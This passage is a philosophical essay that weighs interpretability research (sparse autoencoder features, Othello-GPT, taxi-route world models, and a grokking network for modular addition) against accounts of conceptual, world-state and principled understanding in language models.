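Beckmann and Queloz think the steered model's claim to be the bridge brings this kind of error to mind, but it is a poor example because the researchers forced the feature on. We wouldn't say that someone had misapplied her concept of a dog if a surgeon's electrode made her see one. A better example would be a mistake the model makes without steering. Lisbon has a red suspension bridge that tourists often compare to San Francisco's. If a photograph of it strongly activated the feature and the model went on to describe San Francisco,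 the model would have mistaken one bridge for the other.

Even with a natural case like that, we would have to know the feature's function. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past, a habit they have because such things were usually flies. Williams follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in concluding that a frog fails when it catches something that isn't food. Williams thinks what counts as failure for an LLM depends on the stage of training. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but hardly anyone had heard, so people kept writing that the capital was Warsaw. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed at its task by answering "Warsaw." If developers had also trained it on people's ratings of its answers' accuracy, the same answer would be a failure.

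The feature's weak response to other San Francisco landmarks raises the same difficulty. This response is an error if the feature's function is to detect the bridge, but not if its function is partly to register how closely a text is related to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues also suggest that the strength of the response may reflect the model's confidence, or that the autoencoder may have separated the features badly. Mollo and Millière give a good reason to think that trained features can be wrong, but we can't tell from their argument which of a feature's responses are wrong.

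### Whether features combine and support inference

The best evidence on inference in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from a test by Templeton and colleagues. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, which it could complete with "Sacramento," and then turned off each active feature in turn. The five that mattered most were features for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. In a sentence about his team's biggest rival, which ends in "Boston," the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. So the model drew on a feature when the answer required it, which is closer to what Brandom requires for using a concept than anything his parrot does.

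The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found no informative intermediate steps. The example also shows that a feature's part in an inference is easy to miss, since the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active across the prompt and the California feature was 97th. They could have tested the bridge feature the same way, with a sentence about the capital of the state where the bridge stands.

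An inferentialist might accept all this but still deny that any single feature is a concept, because inferentialists hold that a concept's content comes from its links with other concepts. Grindrod (2026) discusses a similar dispute about words in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. He had argued that LLMs fit holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on its relations to the rest of the language. Millions of features that researchers can interpret one by one suggest instead that meanings are built from parts. Grindrod thinks holism still holds, provided the features are countable.

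Free recombination is harder to show, because a list of active features leaves out who did what to whom. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" would activate the same features for John, Mary and love. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand one of these sentences can understand the other, and that neural networks don't explain why. To meet their challenge, a network must also represent which person fills which role.

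One experiment suggests that LLMs can apply a single relation to many things. Merullo and colleagues, whose work Williams describes, found a vector that a model added to its activations when it went from "Poland" to "Warsaw." They added the same vector when the model was about to name another country:

h(China) + v → "Beijing"
h(Somalia) + v → "Mogadishu"

Here h is the activation for the country and v is the added vector. In 37% of cases the vector had no effect, and in many others it only made the right capital more likely. The generality constraint requires more, but a relation that works for countries it wasn't taken from is a step toward meeting it.

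Cao and Wang (2026), in *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity*, tested roles directly. They fine-tuned T5-small, a small language model, to turn sentences into formulas. "Freya helps Kira" and "Kira is helped by Freya" both become

help(agent = Freya, theme = Kira),

where the theme is the person on the receiving end. Training included passive sentences and sentences with a relative clause, but none with both. The model still got every sentence in the held-out sets right, including those that combined the two.

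A correct formula could come from a shortcut, so Cao and Wang looked for an internal signal that recorded who filled which role. They swapped this signal between matched sentences while the model was writing its answer, and in other trials removed or restored it. These interventions changed the answers more than control interventions did, such as changing the signal for the wrong role. The result held for a larger version of T5 and, on a second set of sentences, for two of three training runs. They also tested a rival explanation, that the model relies on geometric relations spread across its activations, and found no support for any version they had specified in advance.

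They checked their method on 41 cases in which they knew whether the model used the representation. In 34 of them, it did not. Assuming that the model used anything a probe could read was wrong in 13 of those 34 cases, and relying on interventions without further checks was wrong in 7. The full method was wrong once. These results are a good reason to trust their verdict on T5 and to be wary of claims that rest on a single probe or intervention.

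*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports a less favorable result for another small network. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had reported in 2023 that their network could combine made-up words as systematically as people do. The later paper slightly changed the rules of the artificial language and found combinations that the network got wrong. Slight changes to the training examples could also make a network plainly unsystematic. A network may therefore use roles correctly in one family of sentences without having the open-ended ability that Evans described.

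T5-small is far smaller than the LLMs people use now, and Cao and Wang trained it for a single task. There is evidence of inference in somewhat larger systems. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, preeclampsia features linked a patient's symptoms to a further symptom. It is still unknown whether the features of the strongest current models recombine freely.

### Whether the tool finds the model's own features

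Most of the evidence about features in LLMs depends on sparse autoencoders, and a feature found this way may be partly a product of the method. In 2025, Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. By the usual automated scores, the features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. One likely reason is that text itself has structure. Even a random network gives "bridge" a different activation from "river," and an autoencoder can detect the difference.

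This weakens any argument that a model has concepts because its features are easy to label. It weakens the case for the bridge feature less. Nothing would lead a random network to represent a Greek sentence about a bridge and a photograph of that bridge with a common direction, and turning up one of the network's features would not make it produce coherent text about anything.

Another problem is that features change with the size of the autoencoder. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest autoencoder, two in the next and eleven in the largest, each more specific. Researchers choose the size, so they can't infer how many concepts of the city Claude has from the number of San Francisco features alone. Even the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though Claude could list them all.

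The penalty that keeps the number of active features small helps explain this. Suppose an activation is the sum of two perpendicular vectors, each of length 1. An autoencoder can represent it with two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, or with one feature that points along the sum, for a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. If two properties often occur together and the autoencoder has room for another feature, giving the combination its own feature therefore lowers the penalty, whether or not the model processes the combination as a unit.

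The same pressure can make a feature miss some of the cases it appears to cover. In 2024, Chanin and colleagues described a feature that seemed to respond to words beginning with S but did not activate on "short," because a separate feature for "short" had absorbed the information about its first letter. A gap like that would matter for same-tracking. The bridge feature might miss a common way of mentioning the bridge because a more specific feature had absorbed it. The model would then appear not to recognize the bridge, even though the gap came only from how the autoencoder had split the information between features.

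Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not find a unique set of basic units. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some of these features added information the smaller ones had missed. They also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it split a feature for Einstein into parts for "scientist," "Germany" and "famous person." If Einstein is a single feature in one decomposition and a combination in another, we can't use the autoencoder to identify which items are the constituents Fodor had in mind. Hu and colleagues conclude that such features are underdetermined as mechanisms.

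The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. In one large example, only about 30% of the features matched. However, Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual features varied between autoencoders but the subspaces they occupied (the wider sets of directions) were reproducible.

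A more cautious version of Beckmann and Queloz's claim is that a model's concept of San Francisco might correspond to a stable region of its activations, which different autoencoders divide in different ways. Researchers could then look for same-tracking and causal effects in the region as a whole, without deciding whether one feature or eleven is the real concept.

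## Whether tracking the state of a world counts as understanding it

A model might recognize San Francisco in any language and still get most facts about the city wrong. Knowing facts belongs to the middle of the three tiers, state-of-the-world understanding, which covers both facts fixed in the weights by training and facts that change as the model reads.

### From a subject to its attributes

An MLP layer can recall several facts at once. In an idealized example from Beckmann and Queloz, a strongly active Golden Gate Bridge feature makes the layer add roughly

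0.9 × "San Francisco" + 1.0 × "completed in 1937" + 0.8 × "designed by Joseph Strauss"

to the running list, where each phrase stands for the direction of a feature. Intervention experiments by Geva and colleagues (2023) and others support the leading role of MLP layers, though attention heads recall some facts too. Because the recall usually happens at the position of the subject, a model that reads "The Golden Gate Bridge opened in" retrieves facts about the bridge before it has read which one the sentence needs. Attention heads at later positions can then fetch the year.

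A link between features is more useful than a stored sentence because it can work however the text refers to the bridge. But each link can be right or wrong independently of the others, like a line in LOOK-UP's table. Facts about a game in progress depend on one another much more closely, and researchers can check each one.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times, so knowing who placed it doesn't tell you what color it is now.

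The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or E3. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board, or that B4 is next to C4. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship games. On new games, the move ranked most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time for the first copy, 5.17% for the second and 93% for an untrained network.

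To check whether the network had memorized games, the researchers trained another copy without any game that opened with C5. C5 is one of four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of the game tree. The error rate on games it had never seen was only 0.02%. Some positions in those games may have appeared in training, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board. But the network's input contains only moves, so it would have had to learn that two orders lead to the same board.

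Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer, which can compute more complicated functions, were wrong only 1.7% of the time, about one square per board. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on the untrained network, so it could not have computed the board from the moves by itself, but it could still have finished a computation that the trained network had only partly completed.

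Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been looking for the wrong property. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Let s be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours," and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The color of the disc is then

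c = s × t,

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add s and t but can't multiply them. When Nanda and colleagues asked for "mine," "yours" or "empty" instead, linear probes were right 99.6% of the time. This way of recording the board suits the game, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when we state it in terms of one's own discs and the opponent's.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* says this result resolved the worry that the earlier probe had itself computed the board. The result also shows that the worry was partly justified, because the earlier probe had to work out the colors from information the network held in another form.

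Both teams also edited the record. Li and colleagues took 1,000 positions and changed the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square. They had to repeat the edit in several layers because later layers partly undid it. If the edited board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's eight favorite moves and counted the mismatches. The average was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game could reach, it was 0.06, compared with 2.59. Nanda and colleagues did equally well by simply adding a direction to the activations:

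x′ = x + αd,

where d is the direction for "mine," "yours" or "empty" and α sets the strength of the push.

### The jet-stream objection

Beckmann and Queloz discuss an objection to inferring understanding from what a probe can find. A climate model may have no variable for jet streams, the narrow bands of fast wind high in the atmosphere, yet a classifier trained to detect them could find them in the model's numbers. We wouldn't say that the climate model understands jet streams. According to the objection, we therefore shouldn't say that Othello-GPT understands the board just because a probe can find it.

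Their first reply is that the network could have encoded the board in a way no linear probe could read, but instead organized it simply, in a way that matches how a player sees the game. This doesn't fully answer the objection. If a climate model records the wind speed at each place, a linear probe could estimate the strength of a jet stream by averaging the speeds at the right height, since an average is a weighted sum. A linear probe's success shows that the probe needed to do little computation, but not that the model treats what the probe finds as a unit.

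Whether a representation is linear also depends on which quantity we try to decode. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of gravity with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be the more natural quantity for gravity. A model may also need little computation to form a representation that can be decoded linearly. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the "mine" and "yours" probe succeeded even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

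Beckmann and Queloz also point to a spatial resemblance to the board. When they reduced the probe directions for the 64 squares to two dimensions, neighboring squares lay next to each other and roughly formed a grid of rows and columns. This would matter under the definition in *From task structures to world models* (2023), which requires a world model to preserve the structure of what it represents. But Li and colleagues had found a jumbled version of the grid even in a network with random weights, and they suggest that the shape may reflect correlations between neighboring squares. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the method may have produced some of the pattern and that they did not test whether the network relies on it. Even a real resemblance doesn't answer the objection, because the jet stream in a good climate model also has the right shape.

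The edits are better evidence. Kenneth Li compares the network to a crow that has listened to many games through a window and starts calling out legal moves. You find seeds on its perch, laid out like the current position. When you rearrange them, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

A skeptic could answer that changing the winds in a climate model would also move its jet stream, and the storms would follow. But the rest of the model responds to the wind in each place, not to the jet stream as such. In Othello-GPT, researchers can change the network's record of a single square, and the moves that depend on that square change with it. So the squares are more like the winds, which the climate model does represent, than like the jet stream. This reply works for individual squares, but leaves open how well the network combines them.

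### How Othello-GPT works out the board

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after every move. Othello-GPT can't do this, because each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. Each update would therefore need another layer, and Nanda and colleagues point out that the longest games, at 60 moves, would take 60 layers. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to work out each position afresh from the list of moves.

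In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, Lin and colleagues argue that OthelloGPT tracks the board with many local rules. One rule is that if someone plays A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. The researchers also found neurons that respond to particular arrangements of discs. Neurons in just three layers detected about three quarters of the 1,036 arrangements that make some move legal, and did so almost perfectly. When the researchers switched off such a neuron in the middle layers, the move it supported usually became slightly less likely, while the probabilities of other moves hardly changed. They could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm, but they doubted it.

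This looks like what Freeborn calls fractured understanding, though the rules that produce a record can be fractured even if the record is not. The local rules all contribute to one description of 64 squares, and the later neurons respond to arrangements of discs on those squares. If the middle tier is about having the facts, a network can reach it even if it works them out in a messy way. The messiness does count against crediting the network with the principle behind the facts. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) similarly objects that the recovered board lacks the mechanism that generates the moves.

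The network also doesn't always need its internal board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, it often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which the internal board was complete. As pieces fill the actual board, most empty squares become legal moves, so simpler rules may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the network's moves late in the game, which suggests that it uses both methods and makes it harder to tell which one accounts for its legal moves.

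### A street map with impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* why a high rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a program tracks the state of a game. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that always picks a column at random uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in over 99% of positions because columns fill up only near the end.

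Two proposed tests are stricter. A model passes the first if it allows the same continuations after any two sequences of moves that lead to the same state. It passes the second if it allows different continuations after sequences that lead to different states. The continuations have to be long enough to reveal the difference, since two boards can permit the same next move and differ in what they permit only many moves later.

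They applied these tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east." The true map had 4,580 intersections. One network, trained on the shortest routes between places, almost always chose a legal turn. 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, and a linear probe could read the current intersection from its activations 91% of the time. But when two routes led to the same intersection with the same destination, the network allowed the same continuations in only about 10% of cases.

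The researchers also drew the maps that the networks' routes implied, adding a false street only when a route could not otherwise make sense. The map from a network trained on random walks through the city included streets labeled northwest that headed east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. A few slips do not explain this, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

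Next, they forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. When they replaced one turn in a hundred, the network trained on shortest routes reached its destination by a valid route 66% of the time, down from 99%. The table shows the results of replacing one turn in ten, along with results for the two copies of Othello-GPT. The probe figures for Othello come from Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes.

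| Training data | Probe accuracy | Same state treated alike | Valid games or routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | 98.3% | 98% | 99% |
| Othello, championship games | 90.6% | 0% | 1% |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% |

A model's record of the world can be nearly useless once anything unusual happens, even if a probe reads it with about 90% accuracy. On an Othello board, that accuracy means about six squares are wrong. The last row shows that the test of whether a model treats two routes to the same state alike is strict. A model fails on a pair of routes if it allows even one of up to thirty sampled continuations after the first route but rejects it after the second. The network trained on random walks often failed this test but still coped with detours.

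The championship results also weaken one of Beckmann and Queloz's arguments. Li and colleagues had measured how much each square's recorded state affected the network's top-ranked move. In the copy trained on random games, the only squares that mattered were almost always those that made the move legal. In the championship copy, many other squares mattered too. Beckmann and Queloz see this as evidence that the network takes in the position as a system of connected facts. Expert moves do depend on the whole board, so training on them would tend to make the network sensitive to it. But this copy failed to recognize when two openings led to the same board, so sensitivity to many squares doesn't imply a coherent record of them.

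Models probably learn the board better from random games because those games visit many unusual positions. LLMs learn mostly from what people choose to write, which in this respect is more like championship games. Vafa and colleagues also gave LLMs puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. But when two different sets of clues left the same seatings possible, its answers about what could follow matched only 21% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result shows that solving a puzzle doesn't require a consistent record of the possibilities.

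### Orbits without Newton's law

A model might keep an accurate record of a world's state but be able to use it for only one purpose. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests for this by giving a trained network small new tasks whose right answers depend only on the world's state. If the network relies on that state, it should give the same answer to a task whenever the state is the same.

The transformer that predicted planetary orbits did poorly on such tasks. The state there consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. The researchers also trained it to predict the strength of the Sun's pull, which Newton's law gives as

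F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They then used software to look for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. One of them was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance altogether. A simple method that received the true state led to Newton's law every time.

Newton's law is a principle, so a network could lack it and still represent the state of a solar system. The inconsistent answers on the other tasks are stronger evidence against state-of-the-world understanding. They don't show that transformers can't acquire such understanding, since Liu and colleagues later got a network to represent the gravitational force.

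The researchers also tested networks trained on random Othello games. These networks almost always made legal moves. But after learning arbitrary labels for boards from 100 examples, a transformer trained on these games was no better than an untrained one at giving the same label to two move sequences that led to the same board. When the researchers trained a network to output the board itself, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the right legal moves, which they described as recovering "enough of" the board.

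In the same paper, however, a transformer already trained to predict moves correctly judged whether black or white had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that training. Learning the game therefore helped it with other questions about the board, but it didn't reliably use the whole board when it had only a few examples to learn from.

### Keeping track of things in a text

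*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on ordinary language didn't help much and sometimes made the models worse.

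Yuan and Søgaard also found that they could map one model's activations onto another's and get very similar representations. They consider this stronger evidence of a world model than probes provide. But the models had all learned from the same games, which could explain the similarity. The edits to Othello-GPT therefore remain better evidence.

These models had special training on Othello. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how language models follow ordinary descriptions of people putting things somewhere, moving them or taking them away. Suppose a model reads that a key is in a drawer, that Ann moves it to a box, and that Ben adds a coin, and is then asked what is in the box. Tang and colleagues found that the models gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question was clear, rather than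 updating a record of the box after each sentence.

This method handled removals badly because the models marked a removed object with a tag that suppressed it everywhere, not just in the place it had left. If Ben took the key out of the box and later put it in his pocket, the tag could make a model omit the key when asked what was in the pocket. Tang and colleagues used this mechanism to predict several kinds of mistake, confirmed them in the models' behavior, and partly fixed the problem by canceling the tag.

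Even so, *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that quite small models beat people at keeping track of things in naturalistic narratives. A high score doesn't show whether a model kept a running record or assembled the answer at the end. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) addresses this by decoding the state of a story after every sentence and separating what a single activation contains from what a decoder can piece together across several. Otherwise, researchers could credit the model with tracking that their decoder had done.

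Keeping no running record does not necessarily disqualify a model from understanding a world, since Othello-GPT also works out each position afresh. The suppression tag is a more serious problem, because a model that relies on it loses track of which place an object has left.

### How good a record has to be

No single accuracy score can set the pass mark, because some errors matter more than others. A wrong disc in a corner may not affect the next move but still change the disc count. A record is accurate enough when the model can use it reliably for the questions we want to ask, including in unusual positions. The Othello-GPT trained on random games meets this standard for legal moves. The version trained on championship games and the taxi network trained on shortest routes don't, because both soon failed when forced to take detours.

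A record should count as unified to the extent that the model treats the same situation alike, however it came about. The taxi network trained on random walks often failed this test but still found its way around detours, so it deserves some credit for knowing Manhattan, though less than a driver who knows which streets exist.

The model also has to use the record. The edits show that Othello-GPT does so when it predicts legal moves. To test whether it also uses the record for other tasks, researchers could train it to predict which player has more discs, then change the color of a few discs in the record and see whether the answer changes. If the answer changed, the network would be using one record of the board for more than one purpose, which is closer to what we mean by saying that a player knows the position.

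The standard for knowing a single fact is lower. A model can know that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco if its stored link between the bridge and the city is correct, works under different descriptions of the bridge and affects its answers, even if it has most other facts about the city wrong.

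## Whether running a general algorithm amounts to grasping a principle

Othello-GPT tracks the board well, but does so with many local rules, so it is a weak candidate for principled understanding, the highest of the three tiers. The small network that learned clock arithmetic is a much better candidate. Researchers know almost exactly how it adds, and its method works for every pair of numbers it accepts. But a pocket calculator's method is general too, and few people would say that a calculator grasps the principles of arithmetic.

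### How the network adds

Researchers call the network's late change from memorizing to generalizing "grokking," after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. To find out what happens inside a network during this change, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen ones climbed to nearly 100%.

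Take 55 + 71. By hand, the sum is 126, and 126 − 113 leaves 13. The network gets to 13 without subtracting anything, because it places the numbers around a circle. In the simplest version, the number a has the angle

360° × a / 113.

This gives about 175.2° for 55 and 226.2° for 71. Together they make 401.4°, which is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. Since a full turn leads back to the starting point, adding the angles automatically gives the correct remainder.

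The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them with a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

Here that is (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750, which is the cosine of 41.4°. A similar formula gives the sine. The last step compares the result with every possible answer c, from 0 to 112, by computing

score(c) = cos(2πk(55 + 71 − c) / 113).

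The number k is a frequency. At frequency k, every number's angle is k times as large, so the numbers wind around the circle k times.

At k = 1, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and its neighbor 12 scores 0.998, so a tiny error could make the network choose 12. At k = 42, 12 scores only −0.69, but 48, which is far from 13, scores 0.998. No single frequency clearly separates the right answer from every other number, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies. The table weights all five equally, which the real network does only roughly.

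| Frequency | Score of 13 | Score of 12 | Score of 48 | Score of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | −0.52 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | −0.31 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.998 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | 0.79 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −2.0 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Only 13 does well at every frequency. Its closest rivals, 29 and 110, get about half its total.

### Telling the algorithm from the memorized sums

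Few claims about the inside of a neural network are as well supported as this one. Nanda and colleagues inferred the algorithm from regular patterns in the weights and activations, then tested it by intervention. When they removed any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores, its errors grew sharply, and without all five it did no better than chance. Removing all the other frequencies made it slightly more accurate. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP with the formulas they seemed to compute, and the network's accuracy stayed the same.

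The researchers then applied two of these ablations to copies of the network saved throughout training. They removed the five frequencies and measured the network's errors on the training sums to see how much it relied on memory. They kept only those frequencies to see how well the algorithm worked by itself. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied more and more on the algorithm for sums it had already memorized, while its performance on both familiar and new sums barely changed. Its accuracy on new sums rose sharply only after that, as weight decay, the penalty on large weights, removed the memorized answers and left a simpler network.

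So the algorithm was largely in place well before an ordinary test would have revealed it. That seems to support Dr Decode, who judges systems by what is inside them. But the researchers knew which five frequencies to look for because they had already studied the finished network, and they say they could not have predicted from their measures when the change would come. Even if someone had found the algorithm at pass 9,000, the network was still getting most new sums wrong at that point. If a system grasps a principle only once the principle guides what it does, the ordinary test showed roughly when the network grasped this one.

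The result also depends on how researchers train the network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings lead to different circuits for the same task.

### The case for calling this understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. Understanding has to be accurate, and the trigonometric formulas are true. It has to unify different cases, and one procedure now covers sums that the network once stored separately. Someone who grasps an explanation can draw conclusions about new cases, and the network answers new sums correctly. Some philosophers also require justification, and Beckmann and Queloz think the circuit has something like it because the procedure applies widely, the network uses it consistently, and weight decay favored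 it for its simplicity.

The circle does explain why, in clock arithmetic, adding 113 changes nothing and 55 + 71 must have the same answer as 54 + 72. A pupil who had been memorizing the sums and then saw them as turns of a wheel would understand them better.

Still, the pupil would also see that the wheel is the reason the sums come out as they do. The network uses the turns to get its answers, but Nanda and colleagues' analysis doesn't show anything in it that represents the turns as a reason. The claim about justification is weaker still. A scientist who prefers the simpler of two theories can compare them and explain her choice. The network's bias toward simplicity came from a penalty the researchers added, and the network has no way to compare its procedure with another.

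### The calculator objection

A pocket calculator adds correctly, uses one procedure for every sum, and works on numbers nobody has typed into it before. If running a correct, general algorithm is enough to grasp a principle, the calculator grasps addition at least as well as the network does.

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem long before transformers existed. In *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, de Sousa (1991) points out that a falling stone follows the law of gravity perfectly without knowing it. At the other extreme is a cook who has memorized a recipe, consults it in her mind and can say why each step is there. De Sousa is interested in cases in between. To detect an edge, for instance, the visual system in effect solves a calculus problem by computing how fast the change in brightness is itself changing, but it would sound like a joke to say that the eye knows calculus.

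De Sousa quotes Robert Cummins, who distinguishes executing a program from representing it. Saying that a system executes a program describes how its structure leads from one state to the next. The system doesn't need to contain a copy of the program. His example is a cook who carries out a recipe that isn't written down in her head or anywhere else. Nanda and colleagues established that the network executes the circle algorithm. On Cummins's view, that leaves open whether the network represents the principle behind it.

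One way to distinguish the network from the calculator is that the network discovered its procedure, while engineers supplied the calculator's. Beckmann and Queloz emphasize discovery in their account of principled understanding. But this distinction depends on how each system got its procedure. Somebody could work out suitable weights on paper and enter them by hand, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) mentions that Doshi and colleagues derived such a solution for modular multiplication in 2024. A network built this way could run the same algorithm as a trained one, so anyone who credits only the trained network with understanding is no longer judging by mechanism.

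Another reply is to accept that the calculator understands addition a little. This is easier if understanding comes in degrees, and it fits Freeborn's account, which requires only an adequate model that the system uses reliably and that links properly to its target. But it sets a low bar for understanding. We would have to say that the calculator understands addition better than a child who still makes mistakes but can tell that sharing out sweets calls for a different operation.

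A calculator relies on someone else to decide that a problem needs addition, but Claude 3.5 Haiku can often work that out itself. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in it that responds when a number ending in 6 is to be added to one ending in 9. The feature was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although the citation didn't present an addition problem. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds two numbers ending in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

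That is a real difference between an LLM and a calculator, and the researchers found it by examining the LLM's internal mechanisms. But the modular addition network never has to recognize when to add, because its input is always two numbers to be added. If grasping a principle includes knowing when it applies, Beckmann and Queloz's clearest example of principled understanding is more like a calculator than an LLM in this respect.

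### Knowing a rule without being able to state it

People speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Linguists and philosophers often explain this by saying that speakers know the rules tacitly. W. V. Quine objected that many different sets of rules can fit what a speaker says, so it is unclear how we could tell which set she tacitly knows.

Gareth Evans, who also proposed the generality constraint on concepts, gave an answer that applies well to neural networks. He described a language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One person might have learned the meaning of each sentence separately, while another learned the twenty words and how to combine them. They would use the language in exactly the same way, but they would learn and forget differently. If the second person forgot the word for "bald," she would lose ten sentences at once, and if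 she learned a new name, she would gain ten.

Martin Davies turned this into a requirement that, when several inputs and outputs share a pattern, a single mechanism inside the system is responsible for all of them. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies this idea to LLMs and places tacit knowledge between merely conforming to a rule and knowing it explicitly. A system that merely conforms to a rule behaves as the rule says, for whatever reason. A system with explicit knowledge stores the rule and looks it up. In a system with tacit knowledge, the rule describes a mechanism that produces the behavior, but the system does not store the rule itself.

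Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee," so there may be no common signal to trigger a common mechanism. Budding replies that similar representations are enough if they lead to the same processing, and cites experiments in which researchers edited a fact inside an LLM. In Budding's illustration, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin will also mention the Brandenburg Gate when someone asks how to walk to the tower. An edit that carries over to new wordings suggests that one mechanism produces them all, because if the model had memorized each sentence separately, changing one would not have changed the others.

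The modular addition network passes this test more clearly than any LLM. The same five frequencies contribute to every sum, and removing one worsens performance across the whole addition table. While the network was still memorizing, removing them had little effect on the sums it had memorized. So it is reasonable to say that the finished network tacitly knows the rule for modular addition and that the early one did not.

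By the same test, however, the calculator tacitly knows the rule for ordinary addition, because its adding circuit handles every sum. Tacit knowledge distinguishes LOOK-UP from EQUATION, but not a calculator from a mathematician. Budding doesn't claim otherwise, and leaves open whether tacit knowledge is really knowledge, since a speaker can have it without the concepts she would need to state the rule. Kelly similarly cautions in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that a system that represents spatial relations does not automatically understand space.

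### Which rule is it?

Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt in 1982. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Your past answers fit addition, but they also fit "quaddition," which agrees with addition for smaller numbers and gives 5 for everything else. Kripke asked what makes it true that you meant addition all along. One answer he considered is that a machine could embody the rule, but he replied that machines break down. Whether a strange output is a fault or part of the rule depends on what the designer intended, which we can't learn from the machine alone.

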